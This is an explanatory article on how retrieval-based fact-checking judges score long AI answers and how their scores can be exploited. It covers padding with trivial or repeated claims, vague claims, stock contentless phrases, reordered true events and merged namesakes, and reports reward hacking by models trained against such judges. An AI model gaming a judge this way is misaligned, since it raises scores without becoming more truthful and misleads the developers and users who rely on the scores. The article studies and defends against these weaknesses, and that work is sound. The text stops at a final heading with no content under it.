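# How fact-checking judges that rely on search and citations can be exploited

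## How does a judge check claims against retrieved sources?

A retrieval-grounded judge is a language model that decides whether documents support a claim. The documents come from a search or from the claim author's citations. Companies and researchers use these judges to grade long chatbot answers, which contain more statements than people can check cheaply. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check computer-written biographies of 110 to 155 words, at a cost of about $4 per biography. An automatic judge can do the same work on thousands of answers, and developers can train models on the resulting grades.

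The judge grades an answer by how well the retrieved documents support it. Support and truth usually go together, but when they differ, an answer can gain points without becoming truer or more useful. Exploiting a judge means gaining points this way, whether or not anyone intends it. A model can learn to do this during training, and a scoring rule can have the flaw before any model is trained on it.

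### The four steps

Most of these judges split a text into claims, search for evidence on each claim, reach a verdict on it, and add the verdicts up. VeriScore, the method that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, introduced, is a convenient one to follow, since its authors print their prompts and some of their search results. Suppose a chatbot writes this:

B.J. Fogg founded Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab in 1998 to create positive behavior change. It is still the most exciting idea to come out of the university.

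First, a language model splits the paragraph into claims. It goes through one sentence at a time, with a few neighbouring sentences for context, and writes short statements that a judge can check one by one. The opening sentence yields a claim almost unchanged. In the next, the model replaces the pronoun in "its intention" with the lab's name so that the claim can be searched. The last sentence is an opinion, and VeriScore prompts the model to leave out opinions, advice, stories and hypotheticals, so two claims remain.

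Whole sentences are too coarse a unit to check, because many contain both true and false claims. Min and colleagues found that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. But there is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims, and the choice changes the score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. A coarse split gives two claims, "French mathematician" and "philosopher and food critic", which both fail, so the sentence scores 0%. A fine split gives four claims, two of which pass, so it scores 50%. On a large set of generated biographies, Wanner and colleagues found that FActScore's results changed with the splitting method, although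 the texts stayed the same.

VeriScore sends each claim to Google word for word and keeps up to ten results. The evidence is each result's title, link and snippet, the line or two of text that the search engine displays. The judge does not open the pages. Song and colleagues print the ten results they got for the claim about the lab's intention. Several are pages of Stanford's Behavior Design Lab, one is a *Wired* article about Stanford researchers who study persuasive technology, and one is a *Stanford Review* article whose snippet states that Fogg founded the Persuasive Technology Lab in 1998.

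The judge then reads the claim alongside the evidence and gives a verdict. Under VeriScore's stated rule, a claim passes only if the results support every part of it and contradict none of it. The claim about the lab's founding passes if its own search also returns the *Stanford Review* snippet. The claim about the lab's intention fails because no result mentions positive behavior change as that particular lab's aim. Song and colleagues' human annotators, who saw the ten results, all labelled it inconclusive for this reason. The results don't contradict the claim, and it may well be true.

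The paragraph's factual precision is the share of checked claims that the judge marks as supported. Here the judge marks one of the two claims as supported, so the factual precision is 50%.

### What an "unsupported" claim is

The second claim's outcome is common. Song and colleagues had three annotators check 320 claims by hand, using the same kind of search results as evidence. GPT-4 had extracted the claims from chatbot answers. The annotators found support for 176 claims (55%) and a contradiction for only 9 (2.8%). For 128 claims (40%), the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim, and for the remaining 7 (2.2%), the results conflicted. All three annotators labelled 50 of the claims and agreed completely on 82% of those, so careless labelling does not explain why the results left so many claims unsettled.

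Because outright contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single label, "unsupported". Using two labels instead of three also brought the judge's verdicts closer to the annotators' for three of the four language models they tried, all except GPT-4o.

The merged label is easy to misread, though. Annotators marked only 9 of the 144 sampled claims under it as contradicted. For the rest, the search was inconclusive. Song and colleagues investigated 15 inconclusive claims further. Two were too vague to check, and one was supported by the full web page but not by the snippet. More searching on the other twelve found one weak contradiction and no answer for the remaining eleven. A low score can therefore mean either that an answer is wrong or that it covers topics on which ten snippets provide little evidence.

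In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) built a judge that rejects an answer only if it contradicts the retrieved documents. If that rule were applied claim by claim to the labels from Song and colleagues' study, about 95% of the claims would pass, against 55% under VeriScore's rule. Which rule is better depends on which errors a developer is more worried about, but the two rules can be exploited in different ways. A contradiction-only judge would pass a made-up claim so obscure that no retrieved document mentions it.

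### True, supported and cited

A verdict of "supported" can conflate three properties of a claim: it is true, the retrieved evidence supports it, and the page the author cited supports it. Each can hold without the other two.

A judge can reject a true claim because the source it checks lacks the information. For example, a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly says that Taylor Hackford directed the film *The Devil's Advocate*. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that FActScore rejects this claim because it consults Flaherty's Wikipedia page, while the information is on the film's page. If the biography also cites Flaherty's page for the claim, the citation fails too.

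A claim can be supported by the retrieved evidence and still be false. Min and colleagues give an example from Wikipedia. The search-based chatbot Perplexity wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director, and a Wikipedia passage contained the same claim. However, a table in Wikipedia correctly listed one award, and the news article that the passage cited did not support the claim. A judge that retrieves only the faulty passage will pass the claim, and an answer that copied Wikipedia's reference to the news article would carry a citation that does not support it.

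A cited page can be the only source that supports a claim. Suppose an answer says Sherlock Holmes was a real detective who lived at 221B Baker Street, and cites one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories. The story supports this false claim, but a search would bring up encyclopedia entries that describe Holmes as fictional. Wanner and colleagues use Holmes's address to make the general point that these judges test whether a statement fits a given body of text, so a false statement about the real world can pass if the text is fiction.

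Min and colleagues deliberately defined FActScore relative to a source that users trust, because sources conflict, and they don't claim that it measures a single global truth. Their definition assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, that all facts in an answer matter equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well. Most later judges search the open web, which meets the last condition much less well.

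The presence of a citation is weak evidence of any of the three properties. In biographies generated by Perplexity, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones. Two other scores, citation precision and citation recall, measure whether a citation supports its own sentence.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

Grading on factual precision alone rewards chatbots for saying little. A chatbot that writes one safe sentence gets 100%, while an honest, detailed answer can score lower because it is longer. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500.

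SAFE, a method from 2024 (short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), answered this with a combined score named F1@K, and VeriScore adopted it. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer, T the number of checked claims, and K the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full recall. Then

P = S/T

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

P is factual precision and R is recall, which here measures quantity up to a ceiling. It does not measure whether the answer covers the facts that matter. (The formula for S in *VERISCORE* contains a stray factor of 1/|C|, where C is the set of claims; the accompanying text describes S as a count, and only a count makes the other formulas work.)

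When K is 20, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, has a P of 1, an R of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.67. An answer with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, has a P of 0.8, an R of 1 and an F1@K of 0.89. The second answer scores higher even though six of its claims are unsupported. That ranking may be right for someone who wants a full account of a subject but wrong for a patient asking about a dose.

The score therefore depends heavily on K, which the metric's designers must choose. For each kind of question, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per answer across all the models they compared: 26 for biographies, 32 for prompts from the LongFact benchmark, and 4 for a set of short factual questions. On the short questions, Claude 3 Haiku outscored GPT-4o, although a slightly smaller share of its claims had support (72.7% against 74.7%), because it made 5.5 claims per answer and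 GPT-4o made 3.4. SAFE's designers had instead based K on the answer lengths people prefer. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper that reviews these results, reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178.

Small changes to the formula can create new loopholes. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) includes recall expressly to stop models from gaming the score, but its printed formula, R = min(T/K, 1), counts all checked claims, supported or not. Adding four unsupported claims to the earlier answer with 10 supported claims out of 10 lowers precision from 1 to 0.71 but raises recall from 0.5 to 0.7, so F1@K rises from 0.67 to 0.71. With S in the numerator, as in VeriScore, the same four claims would lower the score to 0.59.

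Developers also choose whether to score individual claims or whole responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both measures for conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, so each response had more chances to contain an error.

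### From one Wikipedia page to searching agents

FActScore established the basic method in 2023. It used a language model to break biographies into "atomic facts", retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and asked a judge whether each fact was true or false given those passages. A year later, SAFE switched the search to Google and added steps to rewrite each fact so that it makes sense on its own and to discard facts irrelevant to the question. By default, it also writes a query and runs a search five times for every fact. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer when its steps ran one after another. VeriScore runs only one search per claim and does the rewriting while splitting the answer into claims.

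More searching did not reliably produce better verdicts. Zhao and colleagues asked annotators, who could use the internet freely, to label 786 facts from biographies. FActScore's verdicts matched the majority label on 70.0% of them and SAFE's on 84.5%. Their own judge, BAFE, reached 89.3%. It checks a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google query only for facts the page does not support. They suspect that SAFE's repeated searches returned duplicates and noise, and that snippets often lacked context. Missing context can also lead a judge to confirm a false claim.

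Since 2025, most work has aimed to make these judges faster. Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriScore needs about 60 model and search calls to check a typical 14-sentence answer, which takes around 100 seconds. Their replacement, VeriFastScore, searches for each sentence, pools the snippets, and uses one fine-tuned model to list and judge all the claims in a single pass. It is more than six times as fast. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact, another 2025 pipeline, skips the search for claims on which the model is already confident and gathers longer passages from documents where snippets would give too little evidence.

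Companies also run their own versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two. In one, OpenAI had its model o3 list the factual claims in an answer, then gave them in batches of ten to other copies of o3, which browsed the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. In the other, a separate grader with web access checked answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. This grader agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did, so agreement with humans is an imperfect measure of a grader's accuracy.

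In the newest designs, one model runs the whole procedure. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a model to group related claims, search only where its confidence is low, and reuse what it has found for the other claims in the group. They also tested the older methods side by side on a set of claims with human labels:

| Method | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims that the judge passed |
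|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | 35.9 | 47% |
| SAFE (2024) | 106.9 | 66% |
| VeriScore (2024) | 19.2 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 15.6 | 36% |
| EAVer (2026) | 3.1 | 36% |

The right-hand column gives the false acceptance rate, which is how often a judge passes claims that should fail. (The search counts are averages over this set and a second one.) A false rejection is the opposite error, failing a claim that should pass, as FActScore does with Hackford's film. Someone exploiting a judge benefits from false acceptances, which are common even in the best rows of the table. High overall agreement with human reviewers can hide them. If nine claims in ten deserve to pass, a judge that passes everything agrees with the reviewers 90% of the time. This is how SAFE can have fairly good overall agreement in one study and pass two thirds of the bad claims in another, although the two studies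 also used different texts and different judge models.

### What the verdicts are for

Fact-checking judges were originally built for benchmarks, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore as the standard way to evaluate long answers. A flawed judge makes a benchmark's ranking misleading. Judges' verdicts now also determine which text users see and what models learn.

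A system can use these checks to choose among drafts. It writes several answers, checks each against search results statement by statement, and returns the one the results support best. In *FineVerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini made the right selection 99.2% of the time on questions with a fixed collection of documents, but 89.0% on a benchmark that required the live web.

A judge's scores can also be used to filter training data. For two of the methods they compared, Chen and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and scored them with the VeriScore pipeline. In one, they fine-tuned a model on the best-scoring answer. In the other, they paired answers with a large gap in score and trained the model to prefer the better one. They kept only pairs in which the answers differed in length by less than 10%, because otherwise the model might just learn to write longer answers.

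The most direct use of a judge is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes an answer, receives a score, and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. Slow judges were an obstacle to this training, so Rajendhran and colleagues built a faster one with training in mind. By May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) treated a VeriScore reward and Chen and colleagues' contradiction-only reward as established baselines.

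A model trained against a judge can learn to find and repeat what triggers the judge's occasional errors. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the measured score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which reran several of these training methods, describes a mild case. One of the rewards, FactGRPO, rises with the number of "filler" claims in a biography, which are supported but do not bear on the question. The reward includes a relevance term, but the factuality term outweighs it. Filler claims appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that produces them.

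## Can an answer score well by saying only what is easy to confirm?

The filler claims that earn rewards under FactGRPO are true, and a judge is right to pass them. The score is still misleading because factual precision depends on which claims an answer contains as well as whether they are true. An answer can raise its score by adding claims that are certain to pass, without correcting any of its errors. It can also give a false account using only events that happened.

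### Trivial and repeated claims

A biography with 12 claims, 8 of them supported, has a factual precision of 8/12, or 0.67. If the writer adds 12 trivial truths, such as that the subject has a name and has met other people, and the judge passes them all, precision rises to 20/24, or 0.83, even though the four unsupported claims are still in the text.

F1@K, which combines precision with a count of supported claims, does not prevent this. With K set at 12, the padding raises recall from 8/12 to 1, and F1@K goes from 0.67 to 0.91. The recall term adds to the gain here, since it counts supported claims whatever they are about. Once recall reaches its ceiling, padding continues to pay through precision. If an answer has T claims, U of them unsupported, then adding m true claims gives

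P = 1 − U/(T + m).

In the example U is 4 and T is 12, so 28 trivial claims bring precision to 0.9 and 68 bring it to 0.95.

In the extreme case that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *CORE*, a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by writing "Biden is a human" ten times. To find out how well models can learn such tricks, they wrote sample texts about five people in two styles. In the trivial style, they wrote that the footballer Adil Rami can move, has certain abilities and has some reputation. In the repetitive style, they wrote twenty sentences saying in different words that Rami plays football. They had the model Mistral-7B imitate the samples for many other people, then fine-tuned two models on the results, so that an ordinary request for a biography produced one style or the other.

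| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

Without Core, the remedy from Jiang and colleagues, GPT-2's trivial biographies beat Mistral's normal ones by 28 points on FActScore, although GPT-2 is a much weaker model from 2019. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, and they suspect this is because a model has to know something about a person before it has a fact worth repeating. The tricks also helped little on medical questions, where normal answers already scored 83.4% under SAFE.

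In a second experiment, the researchers took accurate biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims, and appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. With fewer than ten of these sentences added, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore. They never scored higher than the originals when Core was used.

Duplicates also get counted when nobody is trying to exploit the judge. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives an example from October 2026, in which VeriScore credited one biography with two claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader. The only difference was that one had "an" instead of "a". In another biography, VeriScore counted bare song titles as supported claims. Even with no duplicates, the splitting method affects recall as well as precision. In a study of claim splitting, Wanner and colleagues got an average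 of 42.3 valid claims per biography from the finest method they tried and 20.0 from the coarsest. The same text could therefore reach a given K under one splitter and fall well short under another.

### How Core chooses which claims to count

Core sits between claim splitting and checking. It selects some of the claims and passes only those to the judge. Each claim i has a weight w_i and a variable x_i, which is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if it drops it. Core maximises

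Σ w_i x_i

under two conditions. First, no kept claim may entail another, meaning that its truth would guarantee the other's. Second, at least a set share of the kept claims must follow from the sentence they came from, which guards against mistakes in claim splitting.

The weights measure how surprising a claim is. Core starts from a list of statements that are true of almost anyone the text could be about, such as "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". A small language model estimates the probability of claim c given each statement h on the list, and the weight is

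w(c) = min over h of −log p(c | h).

A claim that is certain once we know that Biden is a person has a weight of 0, while a claim with at best a 1% probability has a weight of about 4.6. Core then subtracts a small constant from every weight, so claims that add nothing new fall below zero and drop out.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the selection with a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins. A splitter might extract from it that Collins was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he held this role in 1969. Without the selection, an answer would score four points for one fact. Because each claim entails the ones before it, the selection keeps only one, and the weights favour the most detailed.

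As the table shows, Core sharply lowered the scores of trivial and repetitive texts but lowered those of normal biographies by only a few points. Normal medical answers lost more, falling from 83.4% to 71.3%. Core's results also depend on how well the underlying models recognise entailment, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that it stops every manipulation.

### Vague claims

Vagueness is harder to filter out, because a vague claim is sometimes the honest one. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes using it deliberately. Its method, selective abstraction, estimates a model's confidence in each part of a text and replaces uncertain details with less specific statements. A model unsure whether a bridge opened in 1931 might write that it opened in the early 1930s. A higher confidence threshold makes the text more reliable but less detailed, and the right balance depends on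 what the reader needs.

Factual precision doesn't measure how detailed a claim is. If a specific claim entails a vague one, the vague one is at least as likely to be true, so making a doubtful claim vaguer tends to raise an answer's expected precision. This holds even if a bridge's exact opening date is replaced with the claim that it opened at some point. F1@K doesn't correct for this either, because a vague supported claim adds as much to the count of supported claims as an exact one.

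Core filters out only the least informative of these claims. It uses weights to choose which claims to keep, but then counts each kept claim once, however informative it is. If a biography says only that Collins was a pilot, Core has no more detailed claim to keep instead, so that claim earns as much credit as the full account of his role on Apollo 11.

### Phrases with no content

Some automatic metrics have rewarded text that makes no factual claim about the subject. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that score a summary against a given document, without any search. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each metric scored highest. These included "the document" and "document discusses", so they tried the phrase "the document discusses" both as a complete summary and as an addition to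 real ones. They did the same with a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

On a scale from 0 to 1, these phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on four of the six metrics (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck). Appending them to real summaries added 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace describe as cherry-picked, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. Adding random sentences from the source document to an inaccurate summary also raised its score on most of the metrics, often by at least as much as a real correction did.

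The four metrics affected by the phrases rely on relatively small models trained for this kind of task. GPT-4o-mini is the most relevant exception. Ramprasad and Wallace simply prompted it to rate consistency, which is how most current judges work, and the phrases barely changed its scores. A judge that splits text into claims should also discard an empty phrase before checking, although VeriScore's song titles show that splitters let some non-claims through.

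Results from one prompted model are weak evidence about the judges in use today. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) applied Ramprasad and Wallace's general approach to six metrics on longer documents, using seven kinds of edit that leave the facts unchanged. It remains unclear whether the stock phrases themselves still work on current judges.

### True events in a false order

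A text can also mislead through the order in which it presents facts, without any padding or vagueness. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a woman, Amy, whose partner Mike is violent towards her. She leaves him and later goes out with John. A retelling that puts the outing with John first makes the outing seem to have provoked the violence, which shifts the blame to Amy.

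The retelling has the events in the wrong order, but splitting it into separate claims removes the order. "Mike was violent towards Amy" and "Amy went out with John" both match the source, so a judge that checks them separately has no false claim to reject.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan built a benchmark of such stories, MontageLie, from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into a chronological list of events. A program then shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new story one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the last. A story's difficulty depends on the share of event pairs it reverses. Of the 45 pairs in a ten-event story, the easiest false stories reverse 36 to 40 and the hardest only 3 to 6, so the hardest stay close to the true sequence. Human annotators checked 200 stories and found that nearly all kept the original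 events intact but changed the meaning.

The benchmark measures how often a judge scores a true summary higher than a false one. Guessing gets 50 and a perfect judge gets 100. FActScore, running on GPT-4o-mini, got 50.5 because it gave high scores to true and false summaries alike. Three metrics that work sentence by sentence got between 51.6 and 56.6. When GPT-4o-mini instead read the whole source and summary, it averaged 64.2, the best of the existing methods. Reading the whole text helps, but the model still often failed to score the true summary higher. The models tested were small or mid-sized, and a stronger one might do considerably better.

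Zheng, Lapata and Pan's own method, DoveScore, keeps claim splitting and adds a check on order. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims, such as that octopuses have three hearts, for which order doesn't matter. A model checks every claim against the source, then lists the supported events twice, once in the order the source gives and once in the order the story gives. The score is

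α · S_E · S_O + (1 − α) · S_D,

where S_E and S_D are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims with support, α is the share of all claims that concern events, and S_O is 1 minus the share of event pairs that the story reverses. A story of ten true events with 9 of its 45 pairs reversed gets 0.8, where FActScore would give it 1.

DoveScore reached 65.3 on MontageLie, almost 15 points above FActScore with the same model but only one point above that model when it judged each text as a whole. On the hardest stories, DoveScore got 57.9, slightly below the 59.2 that another model, Qwen3-32B, got when also judging whole texts. The formula partly explains these results, because a story with 3 of 45 event pairs reversed still scores 0.93, and a small mistake in ordering the events can hide the difference.

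Checking the order also requires a source that covers all the events. MontageLie supplies one, but a judge that searches separately for each claim may not find a page that gives the order of two events. True statements can also mislead by omission. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews whose headline and image give readers an impression that the full article does not support, typically because background is missing. Its system detects these omissions by comparing the preview with the article. A judge that checks only the claims in the preview would not look for missing background.

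### Relevance, importance and coverage

Removing duplicates and trivia still leaves facts that are informative but irrelevant. If a biography of an obscure novelist gave the length of her country's longest river, Core would give that claim a high weight, because it can't be predicted from knowing that the subject is a person. Core therefore has an optional relevance test, which sets a claim's weight to zero if the sentence it came from isn't relevant to the request.

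VeriScore's designers dropped SAFE's relevance check, arguing that it also discarded many claims worth checking. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* added a relevance filter back. Among models that gave long answers, precision then fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general factual requests. Two of the paper's authors also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Irrelevant claims therefore probably raise precision by less than those drops suggest, and a filter this strict penalises useful detail along with padding.

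A score can also separate important claims from those that are merely relevant. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced VITAL, a set of scores that count only vital claims. A language model first labels each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question. For the test of these scores, GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions in paragraph form, then made two edited versions of each answer, one with the most important information removed and one with it falsified. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, one edited answer omits the opening sentence that identifies him as Apache, and the other opens by calling him Sioux.

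For questions with a single correct answer, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Normal answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore precision | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Share of vital reference facts covered | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

FActScore barely changed because these answers contained about 22 claims on average, so one false claim lowers the score by less than five points. Only about four of the claims were vital, so the same error lowers VITAL's precision much more. An omission leaves both kinds of precision unchanged and can be detected only by comparing the answer with reference facts from source documents. The measure in the last row of the table gives the clearest signal of a falsified answer, but it also flags 45% of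 the normal answers. The figures do not separate GPT-4o's mistakes from false rejections by the judge.

VITAL should resist trivial padding, because "Geronimo was a person" would not count as vital. But an answer could still repeat a true vital claim in several wordings unless something like Core removes the copies. And if only four of 22 claims count, false details among the other 18 don't lower the score. Weighting every claim by importance would fix this, but Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from. VITAL is also much weaker on open-ended requests such as biographies, which have no single key fact. There, the model labelled about 11 claims per answer as vital, and falsifying one piece of information lowered VITAL's precision only from 82.7% to 75.4%.

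Recall would be harder to inflate if it were measured against a list of facts the answer should contain. Suppose the eight supported claims in the earlier example cover 8 of 12 facts on such a list. Adding 12 trivial truths still raises precision to 0.83, but recall stays at 0.67, so the combined score rises to 0.74 instead of 0.91.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, tested this kind of recall on Formula 1 racing, where timing data supply a complete list of the relevant facts. Models had to explain strategic decisions, such as when a driver stopped for new tyres. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, with 89% of its claims supported, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last of six models on the combined score. The margin was small, and in English the same model came first. When Santillana told five models to state every fact the data supported,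 their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%.

Few subjects come with a complete list of the facts an answer should include. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds one from documents retrieved for the question and gives more weight to the more important facts, so recall also depends on the search. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues encountered this problem with open-ended requests, where normal answers covered only 24% of the reference facts. A good answer about a well-documented subject may include different facts from those in the documents used to build the list.

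*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that patches such as adding event order or importance are not enough, because they still represent an answer as a flat list of separate facts with one extra property attached. It proposes a structured rubric that can also represent how facts belong together and how much of an open-ended topic an answer covers.

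## How can a search confirm a claim that is false?

Padding and reordering raise a score with claims that are individually true, but a judge can also pass a claim that is plainly false. Part of the problem is that the language model giving the verdict can lean toward accepting claims. When Zheng and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B judge claims without search, it passed about 89% of the unsupported ones. Search should correct this leaning by supplying evidence, but it can also return text that seems to confirm the false claim.

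### The claim picks its own evidence

A search returns text that resembles the claim, whether the judge searches for the claim word for word, as VeriScore does, or writes a query based on it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical keyword search, in which a program deletes the common words from the claim and looks for passages that contain any of the rest. A page that repeats a rumour contains nearly every word of such a query, but a page that refutes it may describe the facts in other words and so rank low or not appear.

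*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) documents this preference for shared wording. On a benchmark of scientific claims, retrieval failed mostly when the claim used synonyms for the terms in the relevant abstract. Retrieval also returned longer documents more often, whether or not they were more relevant, because they contain more words close to the claim.

If wording steers the search, a slanted query should produce slanted evidence and perhaps a slanted verdict. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested both effects on the fact-checking system HerO. In HerO, a language model first writes an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, and the system then searches for real passages that resemble the article. Bakke and Heggelund prompted the model to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it, or gave both sides, and ran the rest of the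 system unchanged on 500 claims.

The versions retrieved very different documents, but the share of claims given each verdict changed little. Of all the documents that the supporting and refuting versions retrieved, only 42% were common to both. The overlap between the refuting and balanced versions was 56%. Compared with the unmodified system, the supporting version labelled 4 percentage points more claims "supported" and 4 points fewer "refuted". In the other two versions, no label's share changed by more than 0.8 points.

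This result is encouraging for such judges, but it has limits. The 4 points are a net change, equal to 20 of the 500 claims, so verdicts that flipped in opposite directions would cancel out. The documents came from a collection prepared for the benchmark, which usually contained evidence that settled the claim. The open web may not have such evidence for an obscure claim. The model also refused to write some of the supporting articles, for instance on the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. Refusals affected 94 of the 500 claims but only 5.3% of the articles, so they weakened the slant a little. Bakke and Heggelund tested one system with an 8-billion-parameter model, and they suggest that the different documents may have conveyed the same facts.

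### What a snippet leaves out

A search result can mislead even when the page behind it is accurate. In comparing SAFE with their own judge, BAFE, Zhao and colleagues describe how SAFE checked the true claim that the Brazilian film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's searches kept returning the snippet "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA." The first part appears to be the film's total across all awards, and the second part the heading of the list below it. The snippet had lost the layout that separated them, so SAFE read it as 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. The same misreading would have confirmed a false claim that the film received 50 Academy Award nominations.

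Several of SAFE's five queries returned this same snippet, and the extra copies add no evidence. BAFE's single query also returned the misleading snippet, along with a Wikipedia result and a trade-press article that both gave the number as four.

BAFE also shows the judge the titles of the search results, which SAFE leaves out. It deletes Google's notes listing the query words missing from a page, which Zhao and colleagues found often caused false positives. These notes put words from the claim into the evidence even though the page itself does not contain them.

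These differences help explain why BAFE agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did (89.3% against 84.5%), but BAFE's design mostly corrects false rejections. It searches Google only when Wikipedia fails to support a claim, so the Google step can reverse a rejection but cannot catch a false claim that the Wikipedia step has already accepted.

### One name, two people

In a biography of Dick Hanley, Llama-13b-chat wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer of that name and the death date to an American football figure. Chiang and Lee (2024) point out in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that this biography earns a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it for one Dick Hanley or the other. SAFE and VeriScore replace pronouns with full names to make claims searchable, but this doesn't help when two people share a name.

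Models easily produce such mixtures. Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave models the top five passages for a name and asked for a biography. Four open models tended to merge the people into one. A biography of the explorer John Hemming drew on three men's pages and still scored 100%. Citations would not expose the problem, because each sentence can cite a page that supports it.

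Their remedy, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. The score for Hemming's biography drops to 71%. When human annotators applied the method to biographies by two of the open models, the scores were 8% to 16% lower than under FActScore.

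### Two confirmed halves and a missing link

Many claims link two things, and a search can confirm both without confirming the link. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Pages that report the victory and pages that praise Norris don't show whether the victory led to the reputation. Song and colleagues also discuss the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which VeriScore rejected because no search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the era together.

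VeriScore requires support for every part of a claim, which guards against this error as long as the judge applies the rule strictly and the splitter hasn't already cut the claim in two. Other judges are less strict. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) describes how DEFAME, an automated fact-checker that plans its own searches, handled an invented quotation. The claim was that Amy Coney Barrett had made a remark at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing about having seven children and being used to stupid questions. DEFAME correctly found that Barrett had shown a blank notepad at the hearing, but treated this as support for the remark.

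### When no page contradicts the claim

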